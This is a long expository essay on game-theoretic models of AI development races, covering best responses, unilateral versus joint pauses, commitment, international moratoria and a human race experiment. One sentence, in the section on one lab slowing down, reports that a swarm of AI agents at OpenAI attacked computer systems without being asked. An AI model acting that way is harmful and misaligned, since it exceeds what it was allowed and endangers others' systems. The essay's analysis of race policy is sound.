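Amir (1996), in *Cournot Oligopoly and the Theory of Supermodular Games*, applied Milgrom and Shannon's ordinal theory to this problem and used it to generalize an existence result by William Novshek. The conditions concern whether the price is log-concave or log-convex in output, meaning that its logarithm is concave or convex. Each extra unit of output lowers a log-concave price by a larger percentage than the previous unit did, and a log-convex price by a smaller percentage.

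If the price is log-concave, a firm's best response falls as its rivals produce more, for any cost that rises with the firm's output. For example, a firm might be deciding whether to raise its output from 10 units to 12. If its rivals produce more, the price at 10 units falls, and so does the ratio of the price at 12 units to the price at 10. Any gain in revenue from the two extra units therefore shrinks. If the extra units already reduced revenue, they still do, and they also add to the firm's costs. So higher output by rivals can't make an unprofitable expansion profitable. The straight-line price in the two-market example, 200 minus output, is log-concave.

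Log-convexity of the price makes best responses rise, but only if production is free. Profit is then output times price, so its logarithm is ln h + ln P(a + h), and the cross partial is positive when ln P is convex. If each unit costs a constant amount k, the same argument requires the margin P − k, rather than the price, to be log-convex. This is a much stronger requirement because, as the price approaches k, even a small fall in price removes a large percentage of the margin. This helps to explain why, as Amir discusses, economists regard falling best responses as "typical" when production is costly.

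In Loury's race, the value of a unit of success rate plays the role of price, and it falls by a shrinking percentage as the total rate goes up. Raising the total rate from 1 to 2 cuts the value from 9.09 to 4.76, or by 48 percent, while raising it from 4 to 5 cuts the value by only 20 percent. The value is log-convex at every total, so Amir's condition for falling best responses never holds.

The condition for rising responses requires research to be free, but then every lab would go as fast as it could whatever its rivals did, and there would be no response to predict. If research costs a constant k per unit of rate, the margin is log-convex only while the price is at least 2k. At the lab's best rate, this is equivalent to h being at least a + r, which is the original condition.

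With the quadratic cost, the cross partial of the logarithm of the payoff has the sign of

V/(a + h + r) − (a + h + r) − 2h.

This is about 7.0 when the lab and its rival both have a rate of 0.5, and about −1.9 when the lab has a rate of 1 and its rival a rate of 2. The cross partial of the payoff itself also changes sign, at h = a + r, so the quantity in neither test has the same sign over the whole range.

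Taking logarithms worked for running costs, but here it doesn't determine the direction of a firm's response to its rival, because a cost paid at the start is a separate term, like the added cost in the slump example. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that the logarithm of a firm's profit includes the product of its own technology, its rival's technology and a number B that is never negative. The two firms' advances are therefore complements in log profit, or independent if B is zero. If a large development cost were subtracted from that profit, this assumption would no longer determine the direction either.

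### Rescuing the sign near the equilibrium

A test over the whole range is stricter than a prediction requires, because labs never choose most of the combinations it covers. Amir's later paper on the Cournot case, *Ordinal versus cardinal complementarity*, derives conditions for falling best responses that apply the test only to outputs a firm would choose in response to its rivals. It also gives a counterexample in which best responses fall even though neither test over the whole range, on payoffs or on rankings, holds.

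For two equal labs in Loury's race, a short elimination argument narrows the range of rates to consider. A lab's best response never exceeds 1.12, so neither lab should expect its rival to go faster than that. Against a rival's rate between 0 and 1.12, a lab's best rate is at least 0.73. Once both labs know this, each expects its rival's rate to be between 0.73 and 1.12, and its own best rate is then between 1.11 and 1.12. The best response slopes downward throughout that narrow range, since it begins to fall when the rival's rate reaches 1.02. The two labs' rates are therefore substitutes there, and reversing one lab's scale is legitimate. For example, raising Lab 1's prize from 10 to 11 increases its rate from 1.12 to 1.17 and lowers Lab 2's from 1.117 to 1.116.

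This fix is fragile because even a modest lead can make the two labs respond in opposite ways. If Lab 1's prize is 12 instead, it chooses a rate of 1.22 while Lab 2 chooses 1.11. Lab 1's rate now exceeds Lab 2's rate plus the discount rate, so Lab 1's best response slopes upward while Lab 2's still slopes downward. A large policy change can also reverse the direction of a lab's response. With the original prize, a small cut by Lab 2 would lead Lab 1 to speed up a little, but if Lab 2 drops to 0.5, Lab 1's best response falls to 1.07.

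*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that if labs are very patient and each unit of success rate costs the same, Loury's race becomes a Tullock contest, a standard model in which each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. (A formula that turns efforts into chances of winning is called a contest success function.) When r is zero, a lab's best response rises with its rivals' effort if its chance of winning is above one half, and falls if it is below. Two equal labs are then at the turning point, where neither reacts to a small change in the other's effort.

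With three equal labs, the downward slope of each lab's best response is much more secure. Each lab has a rate of 1.05 against its rivals' combined 2.09, and its best response would turn upward only if its rate exceeded that combined rate. The slope is about −0.10, five times as steep as with two labs. But reversing one lab's scale no longer works with three labs.

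## One lab slows down while its rivals do not have to

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it revised the policy and dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. It argued that if careful developers stop while others go ahead, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. People who favor unilateral promises expect rivals to follow a good example. They can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year of Anthropic's first one.

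In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The essay proposes three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second step, which includes limits on speed, requires companies in democratic countries to act together, with help from their governments. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

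In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that includes speed limits. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also describes how rivals come to copy good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in it. This amounts to claiming that safety practices are strategic complements. His case for coordinating speed rests instead on the commercial advantage that a lab could lose by slowing alone.

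On September 29, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the White House said that the companies would set minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news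 agency Sputnik.

Both sides of this dispute predict what rivals will do when one lab slows down. Gan's race model shows what those predictions depend on.

### How rivals react to a slower lab

In Gan's race, a surviving lab is worth B + Πp before discounting, where B is its value without the prize, Π is the prize and p is its chance of winning. Gan takes that chance from a logit contest:

p_i = exp(−κT_i) / [exp(−κT₁) + … + exp(−κT_N)].

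T_i is lab i's arrival date in months, and κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. In the main scenario κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and gives a lab a 55 percent chance of beating two rivals that are both a year behind. The odds depend only on the gap in months, whereas in ratio-form contests they depend on the ratio of the players' efforts.

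The labs' choices interact only through the prize term, which is ln(B + Πp) in the logarithm of the payoff. Arriving a month earlier adds κq(p) to it, where q(p) = Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp) is the expression that gave the direction of the response in the earlier example. If τ is the number of months that a little more research saves, the cross partial for labs i and j is

−κ² τ_i τ_j p_i p_j q′(p_i).

Everything in front of q′ is negative, so speeds are complements where q falls as p rises. The slope of q has the same sign as B(1 − 2p) − Πp². Setting p = 1/N, as when all labs are level, gives the earlier threshold of Π/B = N(N − 2). More generally, a lab slows down in response to a slightly slower rival if its own chance of winning is above

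1 / (1 + √(1 + Π/B)),

and speeds up if its chance is below that.

A complete stop is a much larger change, because it raises each remaining lab's chance from 1/N to 1/(N − 1). Comparing q at these two values gives a lower threshold, N² − 3N + 1. The next table shows the multiple of B that the prize must exceed for the other labs to slow down, if all labs start level and incentives for speed lead to more research.

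| Number of labs | One lab slows slightly | One lab stops completely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 |

With three labs and a prize twice as large as B, a modest slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up, but a complete stop makes them slow down. Someone who first tried promising a small slowdown and saw rivals accelerate could wrongly conclude that promising a large one would also make them accelerate.

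In Gan's main scenario, the prize is three times B. With three evenly matched labs, q is then at its peak, so a small change in p has almost no effect on q, but a large change in either direction lowers it. When one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, each rival's chance of winning rises from 33 to about 49 percent, well into the range where speeds are complements. Because the rivals now have more to lose in a disaster, they cut their own research shares from 50 to 35 percent.

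The prize of three times B is an assumption that can't be checked by observing how fast labs race, because their speed reveals only the product of κ and the prize's share of all the value at stake. A prize equal to B with κ twice as large would satisfy the same condition for racing at 50 percent, and so would a prize of nine times B with κ a third smaller. But if one lab slowed down slightly, its rivals would speed up in the first case and slow down in the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much a lab is still worth after losing the race.

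### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan compares one lab's restraint with a rule that holds all three labs to the same low research share. The payoffs in the last two rows of the next table come from applying the model's formula to the other figures.

| | All three race | One lab nearly stops | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained lab's research share | 50% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Rivals' research share | 50% | 35% | 0.06% |
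| Restrained lab's chance of the prize | 33% | 1% | 33% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| Restrained lab's payoff | 0.48B | 0.38B | 1.6B |
| Each rival's payoff | 0.48B | 1.0B | 1.6B |

When only one lab slows down, the risk falls by about a quarter as much as it does under the common rule. That lab loses a fifth of its payoff while its rivals' payoffs double, so each lab would much rather another lab slowed down. Smaller cuts reduce the restrained lab's payoff less. At a research share of 5 percent, it loses only about 3 percent of its payoff, and the risk falls to 65 percent.

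Most of the fall from 75 to 57 percent comes from the restrained lab's own slowdown. If its rivals had kept using 50 percent of their compute for research, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so their response accounts for 4 of the 18 points. If both had gone up to the 95 percent limit, the risk would still have fallen, to about 68 percent. A cut this large therefore lowers the risk whichever way the rivals move, because each lab contributes a third of the hazard when all choose the same speed, and labs that already use half their compute for research can't add much more hazard by speeding up.

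This model assumes all labs are equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main argument from February. Suppose three labs are equally likely to win, and the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster is 2 percent for the careful lab and 10 percent for each of the others. The overall risk is 7.3 percent. If the careful lab drops out, the risk rises to 10 percent, even if its rivals don't speed up. For this argument to hold, the careful lab's system must be a good deal safer than the others, and the extra time must do little to make the remaining labs' systems safer.

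A joint promise to follow the common rule would not hold by itself. Each lab would gain by speeding up again, since the other two would no longer be racing it. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so no lab can punish a broken promise later, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

The sizes depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. The 18-month race, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent racing share and then fitted κ to reproduce it. Gan also fitted the productivity of safety research, to match the group's judgment that strict safety requirements would cut the risk to 40 percent. If racing carries a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69.

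### Safety audits, more labs and open source

The accord requires audits and leaves speed alone. To see what that does in the model, ask how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle. Under a common rule it is just the discount rate r, or 0.25 percent a month. For a racing lab it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of all the value at stake. In the main scenario this comes to 8.3 percent a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 of it, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

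Audits change none of these terms, though they may lead labs to do more safety work. If a regulator forced every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing labs would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Labs also race faster if safety research becomes more productive. If productivity rose by a quarter and speed did not change, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. This is risk compensation again, though here it offsets only about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

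An additional lab raises the hurdle for the others, because each has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the hazard. As the number of labs goes from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0 to 8.3 to 10.6 percent a month, research shares rise from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, and the risk rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. More labs also raise the threshold at which speeds become complements, so one lab's restraint is less likely to slow the others.

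These figures assume that the total hazard at a given common speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of hazard instead, research shares can fall as labs enter. The overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, but no theorem guarantees that it always will.

In this model, open source lowers average research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would choose. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so it affects the hazard and the arrival date in the same proportion, and the lab weighs the two as the common rule would. The hurdle therefore drops to r.

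That result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. If they publish late or keep some findings private, some of the competition between them returns. The model also leaves out the help that published findings give foreign rivals. Because labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, it can't represent a lab that speeds up to sell a better product next month.

### When total speed falls although rivals accelerate

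Even if speeds are substitutes, a slowdown by one lab can still slow the race as a whole. Let s be the change in a lab's best response when one rival speeds up by one unit, and suppose all N labs are alike. If one lab cuts its speed by a small unit, the others respond both to the cut and to each other, and total speed falls by

(1 + s) / (1 − (N − 2)s).

When s is negative, the denominator is positive, so total speed falls as long as s is above −1, meaning that each lab makes up less than the whole of any cut by a rival. In the earlier example where two rivals each sped up by 0.6 units, s would have to be −1.5. That race would be unstable, because if one lab slowed a little, another would speed up by more than that, the first would then slow by even more, and so on. In a stable race between identical labs with substitute speeds, a small cut by one of them therefore always lowers total speed.

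An argument without derivatives covers large cuts and labs that differ from one another. It applies to aggregative games, in which each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total of everyone's choices. Suppose each rival slows down when the others' total rises, but always by less than that rise. Then a higher overall total always goes with a lower speed for each rival. So when Lab 1 slows down, the overall total must fall. If it did not, no rival would be going faster than before, and since Lab 1 is going slower, the total would have fallen, which is a contradiction.

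Loury's race, where labs pay for research at the start, meets this condition. If one of three equal labs leaves, the other two speed up, but total speed falls from 3.1 to 2.2. The risk still rises under both assumptions used earlier for that race, under one because the winner is hastier and under the other because the race lasts longer.

When investments come in large blocks, one lab's slowdown can raise the total speed of all labs. Suppose a rival can either stay out, with a speed of 0, or build a data center that gives it a speed of 4, and building is worthwhile only if Lab 1's speed is below 3. If Lab 1 slows from 3 to 2, the rival builds, and total speed doubles from 3 to 6.

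In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning depends on the sum of the terms exp(−κT), so the argument applies to that sum. It doesn't automatically apply to the sum of research shares or to the hazard, because both are nonlinear functions of the arrival date.

### When a lab gains by binding itself

A lab might also bind itself for purely selfish reasons. At the racing equilibrium it has already chosen its best speed, so a small change in that speed affects its payoff mainly through how its rivals react. In Gan's model, a rival's slowdown always helps the lab, since it lowers the hazard and raises the lab's chance of the prize. The lab therefore gains by binding itself to go slightly slower if the prize is above the threshold of N(N − 2) times B, and slightly faster if the prize is below it.

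Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified commitments of this kind in a 1984 article, *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. They asked whether an early investment makes a firm tougher or softer in later competition, and whether the later choices are complements or substitutes. Applied to labs that choose their speed, the classification looks like this:

| | Speeds are complements | Speeds are substitutes |
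|---|---|---|
| The investment makes the lab race harder | Hold back ("puppy dog") | Invest heavily ("top dog") |
| The investment makes the lab race less hard | Invest heavily ("fat cat") | Hold back ("lean and hungry look") |

A long contract for research compute might belong in the top row, because a lab that has already paid for the compute has less reason to slow down. A large existing business that a disaster would destroy belongs in the bottom row. The two-market example of Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer fits the lower right cell. Selling in the first market made Firm A softer in the second, where outputs were substitutes, so at a price of 55 it would have done better staying out of the first market.

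The table assumes that the rival stays in the race. A lab that wants to drive a rival out, or keep a new one from entering, should look tough in both columns, so it would avoid promising restraint even if speeds were complements.

Commitments work only if rivals see them and believe them. Anthropic made a written promise to pause and later removed it, so its rivals have some reason to discount the next one. Outside evaluators might help, and Amodei describes them as the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. A lab that lets evaluators in before promising to slow down could make that promise more believable.

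### A leading country that pauses alone

Amodei and others worry about foreign rivals as well as domestic ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up what the leader has discovered. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

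If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own slow research. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and it had been keeping pace until then, catching up takes

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times as long as the original lead. If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice the lead. Gan's full model gives the same answer, with a six-month lead and 12 months to catch up.

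In this part of the model, Gan fixes the follower's program at full effort whatever the leader does. The follower still slows down when the leader pauses, because it has less to copy, so its progress moves in the same direction as the leader's.

If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, and if both pause, it falls to 27 percent. The leader's pause therefore achieves nearly all of the reduction that a joint pause would, whereas in the three-lab model one lab's restraint achieved about a quarter of the joint reduction. In the race, 67 of the 80 percentage points come from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's, so the leader can remove most of the danger by itself. It also has a year to do so before the follower overtakes it.

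These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes the race, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other country's systems from causing harm. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until the follower also finishes, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The assumption about when the danger ends affects the result more than any response by the follower.

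A pause longer than 12 months requires both countries, because after that the follower overtakes a leader that is still waiting. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, if danger ends with the first arrival. The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower, which is one purpose of the export controls that Amodei wants to keep. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leading labs, extends it to 14.9 months.

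The follower also changes which domestic rules are safe. The common rule from the three-lab model, with a research share of 0.06 percent, would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. Another rule slows development whenever the monthly hazard reaches a ceiling. If the follower is ignored, this rule lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower included, it raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage.

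### Whether a joint pause would last

Gan models whether two countries would keep to a pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country gains by advancing whatever the other does, by 0.7 if the other pauses and by 0.4 if it advances, so the only equilibrium is for both to advance. The choices are substitutes because a country gains more from advancing when the other pauses.

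Suppose that inspectors discover a secret advance in time with probability d. If they do, the other country restarts its program and both get 1.0. Advancing against a country that pauses now gains 0.7 − 2.2d, which reaches zero when d is about 32 percent, so even fairly unreliable inspections can deter cheating. At that value of d, advancing against a country that is itself advancing still gains 0.4 × (1 − d), or about 0.27. Monitoring turns the choices into complements, and joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria.

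The pause becomes harder to police as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing while both countries hold their capabilities still, so a secret program started later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have less time to reach the same 32 percent, and monitoring costs more. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds what each country gains from the pause after about 19 months. Halving the monitoring cost extends this limit to about 32 months, and requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research extends it to about 25. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these figures show which way each change moves the limit, not how long a treaty would last.

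More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and without diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two countries could not sustain a pause even at the start.

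## A leader and a laggard competing for one prize

In Gan's model of two countries, the follower works at full effort whatever the leader does. If both sides can adjust their speed, the side that is ahead and the side that is behind usually respond to each other in opposite ways. The simplest model that shows this is Gordon Tullock's contest of 1980, the special case of Loury's race in which each lab's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If a lab chooses speed x, its rival chooses y and the prize is V, then

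payoff = V × x/(x + y) − x.

A little more speed is worth its cost until Vy/(x + y)² falls to 1. The best response is therefore

x = √(Vy) − y,

or zero if this is negative. The next table uses a prize of 100.

| Rival's speed | Best response | Chance of winning | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 36 | 24 | 40% | 60 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | 70 |

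A lab's best response rises with its rival's speed until the two are equally fast and then falls, because extra speed is most likely to decide the outcome when the race is close. A slow rival that speeds up makes the race closer and gives the lab ahead more reason to hurry, while a fast rival that speeds up widens the gap and gives the lab behind less reason to try. The cross partial is V(x − y)/(x + y)³, which is positive for the faster lab and negative for the slower one. Speeds are therefore strategic complements for the leader and strategic substitutes for the laggard.

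### What happens when one side slows down

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 25 to the laggard. (A laggard that valued the prize at 100 but paid four times as much for each unit of speed would make the same choices.) In equilibrium, the leader chooses a speed of 16 and the laggard chooses 4. The next table shows what happens if a policy holds one of them to a lower speed and the other responds. For the last row, the winner's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster if the leader wins and a 10 percent chance if the laggard wins.

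| | Equilibrium | Leader held to 9 | Leader held to 1 | Laggard held to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed | 16 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Laggard's speed | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Total speed | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 80% | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Risk of disaster | 3.6% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 2.8% |

The laggard speeds up when the leader slows to 9, but when the laggard slows to 1, the leader slows too, by more than twice as much. If the leader nearly stops, the laggard returns to a speed of 4 because it is now ahead and no longer needs to hurry.

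When one lab slows, total speed falls in every case, because it equals the square root of the product of the slowed lab's speed and the other lab's prize. If the danger depends on total speed, slowing either lab reduces it. If the danger depends mainly on who wins, slowing a careful leader raises it and slowing a careless laggard lowers it.

The theorems for supermodular games don't apply here, just as they don't for the unequal countries in the moratorium model. The leader speeds up when the laggard does, but the laggard slows down when the leader speeds up. Reversing the sign of one lab's speed doesn't help, because it flips both slopes and they still have opposite signs. The labs' responses also circle around the equilibrium instead of moving steadily toward it. If the laggard speeds up from 4 to 5, the leader responds with 17.4, the laggard falls back to 3.5, and the leader slows to 15.2.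 Someone who saw only one of these steps could conclude that the labs copy each other or that they do the opposite, depending on the step.

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) proves that each contest in a large family of two-player contests, including this one, has at most one equilibrium in which both players compete without randomizing. There is therefore no tipping point between two such equilibria.

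### Who gains by committing first

A lab always benefits when its rival slows down, so it would like to commit to whatever speed makes the rival do so. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) applies this idea to a favorite, whose chance of winning in equilibrium is above one half, and an underdog, whose chance is below it. The favorite commits to more effort than it would exert in equilibrium, which discourages the underdog (Fudenberg and Tirole's "top dog" strategy). The underdog commits to less, which lets the favorite relax (their "puppy dog" strategy).

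| | Both choose at once | Leader commits first | Laggard commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed | 16 | 25 | 10.9 |
| Laggard's speed | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Total speed | 20 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Leader's payoff | 64 | 75 | 76.6 |
| Laggard's payoff | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |

In this example, a leader that commits first goes just fast enough to make the laggard give up. Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (a reprint of their 1992 comment on Dixit's article), point out that the order of moves affects the social cost, since the players spend more in total if the favorite moves first and less if the underdog does.

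They also asked who would choose to go first, as Wolfgang Leininger did independently. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, explain that both papers add an earlier stage in which each player decides whether to set its effort early or late. The underdog then always moves first, and both players prefer this order to any other. The reason, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that the laggard does best by committing to a low speed, and the leader does better by waiting for that commitment than by committing first.

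This suggests that the laggard should slow down first, whereas people in the debate about pacing mostly ask the leading labs to do so. If the leader commits to a speed of 9, its payoff falls from 64 to 51, while the laggard's rises from 1 to 4. A credible promise of restraint from the laggard raises both payoffs. However, the example assumes that the laggard cares only about its chance of winning and its costs. In some models, a lab that is behind can also deploy a system before the system is safe.

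With two equal labs, neither gains from a commitment. Dixit showed this for small changes, and Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proved it for changes of any size in contests of this general type. With more than two equal labs, a lab does gain by committing, but only to more speed. Dixit found that any player will overcommit if none of its rivals has a better than even chance of winning. Each of those rivals is then in the laggard's position and slows down when it sees another player go faster. In this model, a selfish lab in a close race among three or four would therefore have no reason to promise restraint.

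### How far the result depends on the formula

In a Tullock contest, a lab with a speed of 2 beats a rival with a speed of 1 two times in three, but 102 against 101 is almost an even race. In a difference-form contest such as Gan's, the two cases would give the same odds. For two labs that choose their speeds, a common version is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k measures how much a given gap counts. The cross partial of p is k²p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half. The leader again sees complements and the laggard substitutes.

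Whatever formula converts speeds into chances of winning, the two players' chances add up to one. So if a rival's extra speed makes one player's own speed more effective, that player's extra speed must make the rival's less effective by the same amount. Speeds therefore can't be complements for both players or substitutes for both when the prize is fixed and each player's effort, apart from changing the chances of winning, affects only its own payoff. The formula determines only for which player they are complements and for which they are substitutes.

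Kirkegaard shows that efforts are strategic complements for the favorite, rather than the underdog, in a family of contests that includes both the ratio form and the usual difference forms. Each player's result is random, with odds that depend on effort, and the better result wins. The main condition is that when the bar for a result is high, a little extra effort raises a hard-working player's chance of clearing it by more, relative to a lazy player's, than when the bar is low. Each player must also be able to match the other's odds with some level of effort, though perhaps at a different cost.

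Two predictions about policy hold for the whole family. If the prize becomes less valuable to the laggard, both players slow down. If it becomes less valuable to the leader, but the leader stays ahead, the leader slows down and the laggard speeds up. In the example, cutting the laggard's prize from 25 to 20 changes the speeds from 16 and 4 to 13.9 and 2.8. Cutting the leader's prize from 100 to 50 instead changes them to 11.1 and 5.6. How total effort changes as the players become more unequal, however, depends on the formula.

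The pattern can break down in several ways:

- **Breakthroughs.** Suppose each lab either makes a breakthrough or doesn't, with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and a coin toss decides the race if both or neither do. Lab 1's chance of winning is then ½ + (a₁ − a₂)/2. The value of its effort doesn't depend on a₂, so neither lab responds to the other.
- **Different kinds of luck.** Suppose Lab 1's results are predictable, while Lab 2 usually has a little luck and occasionally a lot (an exponential distribution). If Lab 1's chance of winning is 40 percent, it is the underdog, yet it has more reason to hurry when Lab 2 speeds up. Its lead shrinks to a size that Lab 2's luck is more likely to match, so a little extra speed decides more races.
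- **A shared cost.** Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi let effort reduce the value of the prize for both players. The favorite may then move first, the players may choose at the same time, and even equal players can gain from commitment.

The shared cost matters most for AI, because a disaster would destroy the prize for everyone. In the extreme case, speed costs nothing, but each unit of either lab's speed adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. The payoff becomes V × x/(x + y) × e^(−0.02(x + y)). The cross partial of its logarithm is 1/(x + y)², which is always positive, so speeds are complements for both labs. The best responses to rival speeds of 9, 25 and 49 are about 17, 25 and 31, compared with 21, 25 and 21 in the Tullock contest. Gan's race lies between this case and the Tullock contest, and comes closer to complements for both labs as the prize grows.

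### How people behave when they are behind

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a laboratory test of some of this. Favorites who moved first did choose more effort than in the equilibrium without commitment. Underdogs often chose the best response to what they saw, and the players spent more in total. This evidence is fairly direct because the second mover knows the rival's effort, so researchers can compare the response with the best-response formula.

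In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment framed as an AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the sixth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

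The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player's unsafe choices therefore put only that player's own earnings at risk of a setback.

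Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced. Domingos and Han later added a condition with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

The findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analyses, which Domingos and Han ran after seeing these results. The analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

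The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only with a control for the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, each step of lead was instead associated with roughly 20 percent higher estimated odds. In the simpler model that doesn't separate these cases, being behind was not associated with more Unsafe choices.

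If these people behaved like the leader and laggard in a Tullock contest, players who were ahead would match a rival's Unsafe choice and players who were behind would back off. The estimated difference between players ahead and players behind has the predicted sign, but it is about as large as its standard error. Even a player one step behind seems to match the rival.

But matching isn't necessarily a best response. In the single-round payoffs, Unsafe earns 1.4 units more than Safe whatever the rival does, so any reason to match must come from the prize and the risk, or from something outside the payoffs, such as a habit of reciprocity. Domingos and Han also warn that the estimates don't isolate the effect of one move on the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened before.

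People chose Unsafe equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, which is better evidence that they were not calculating best responses precisely. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player can do the same or start with Safe and copy the rival from then on. Copying keeps the player half a step behind, so it earns no prize but never faces a setback, and it brings in 16.6 units on average. Always choosing Unsafe brings in 27.2 units if the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 6.8 if it is 90 percent. A player who worked this out would therefore prefer always choosing Unsafe at 60 percent and copying at 90 percent.

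### Language models in the same game

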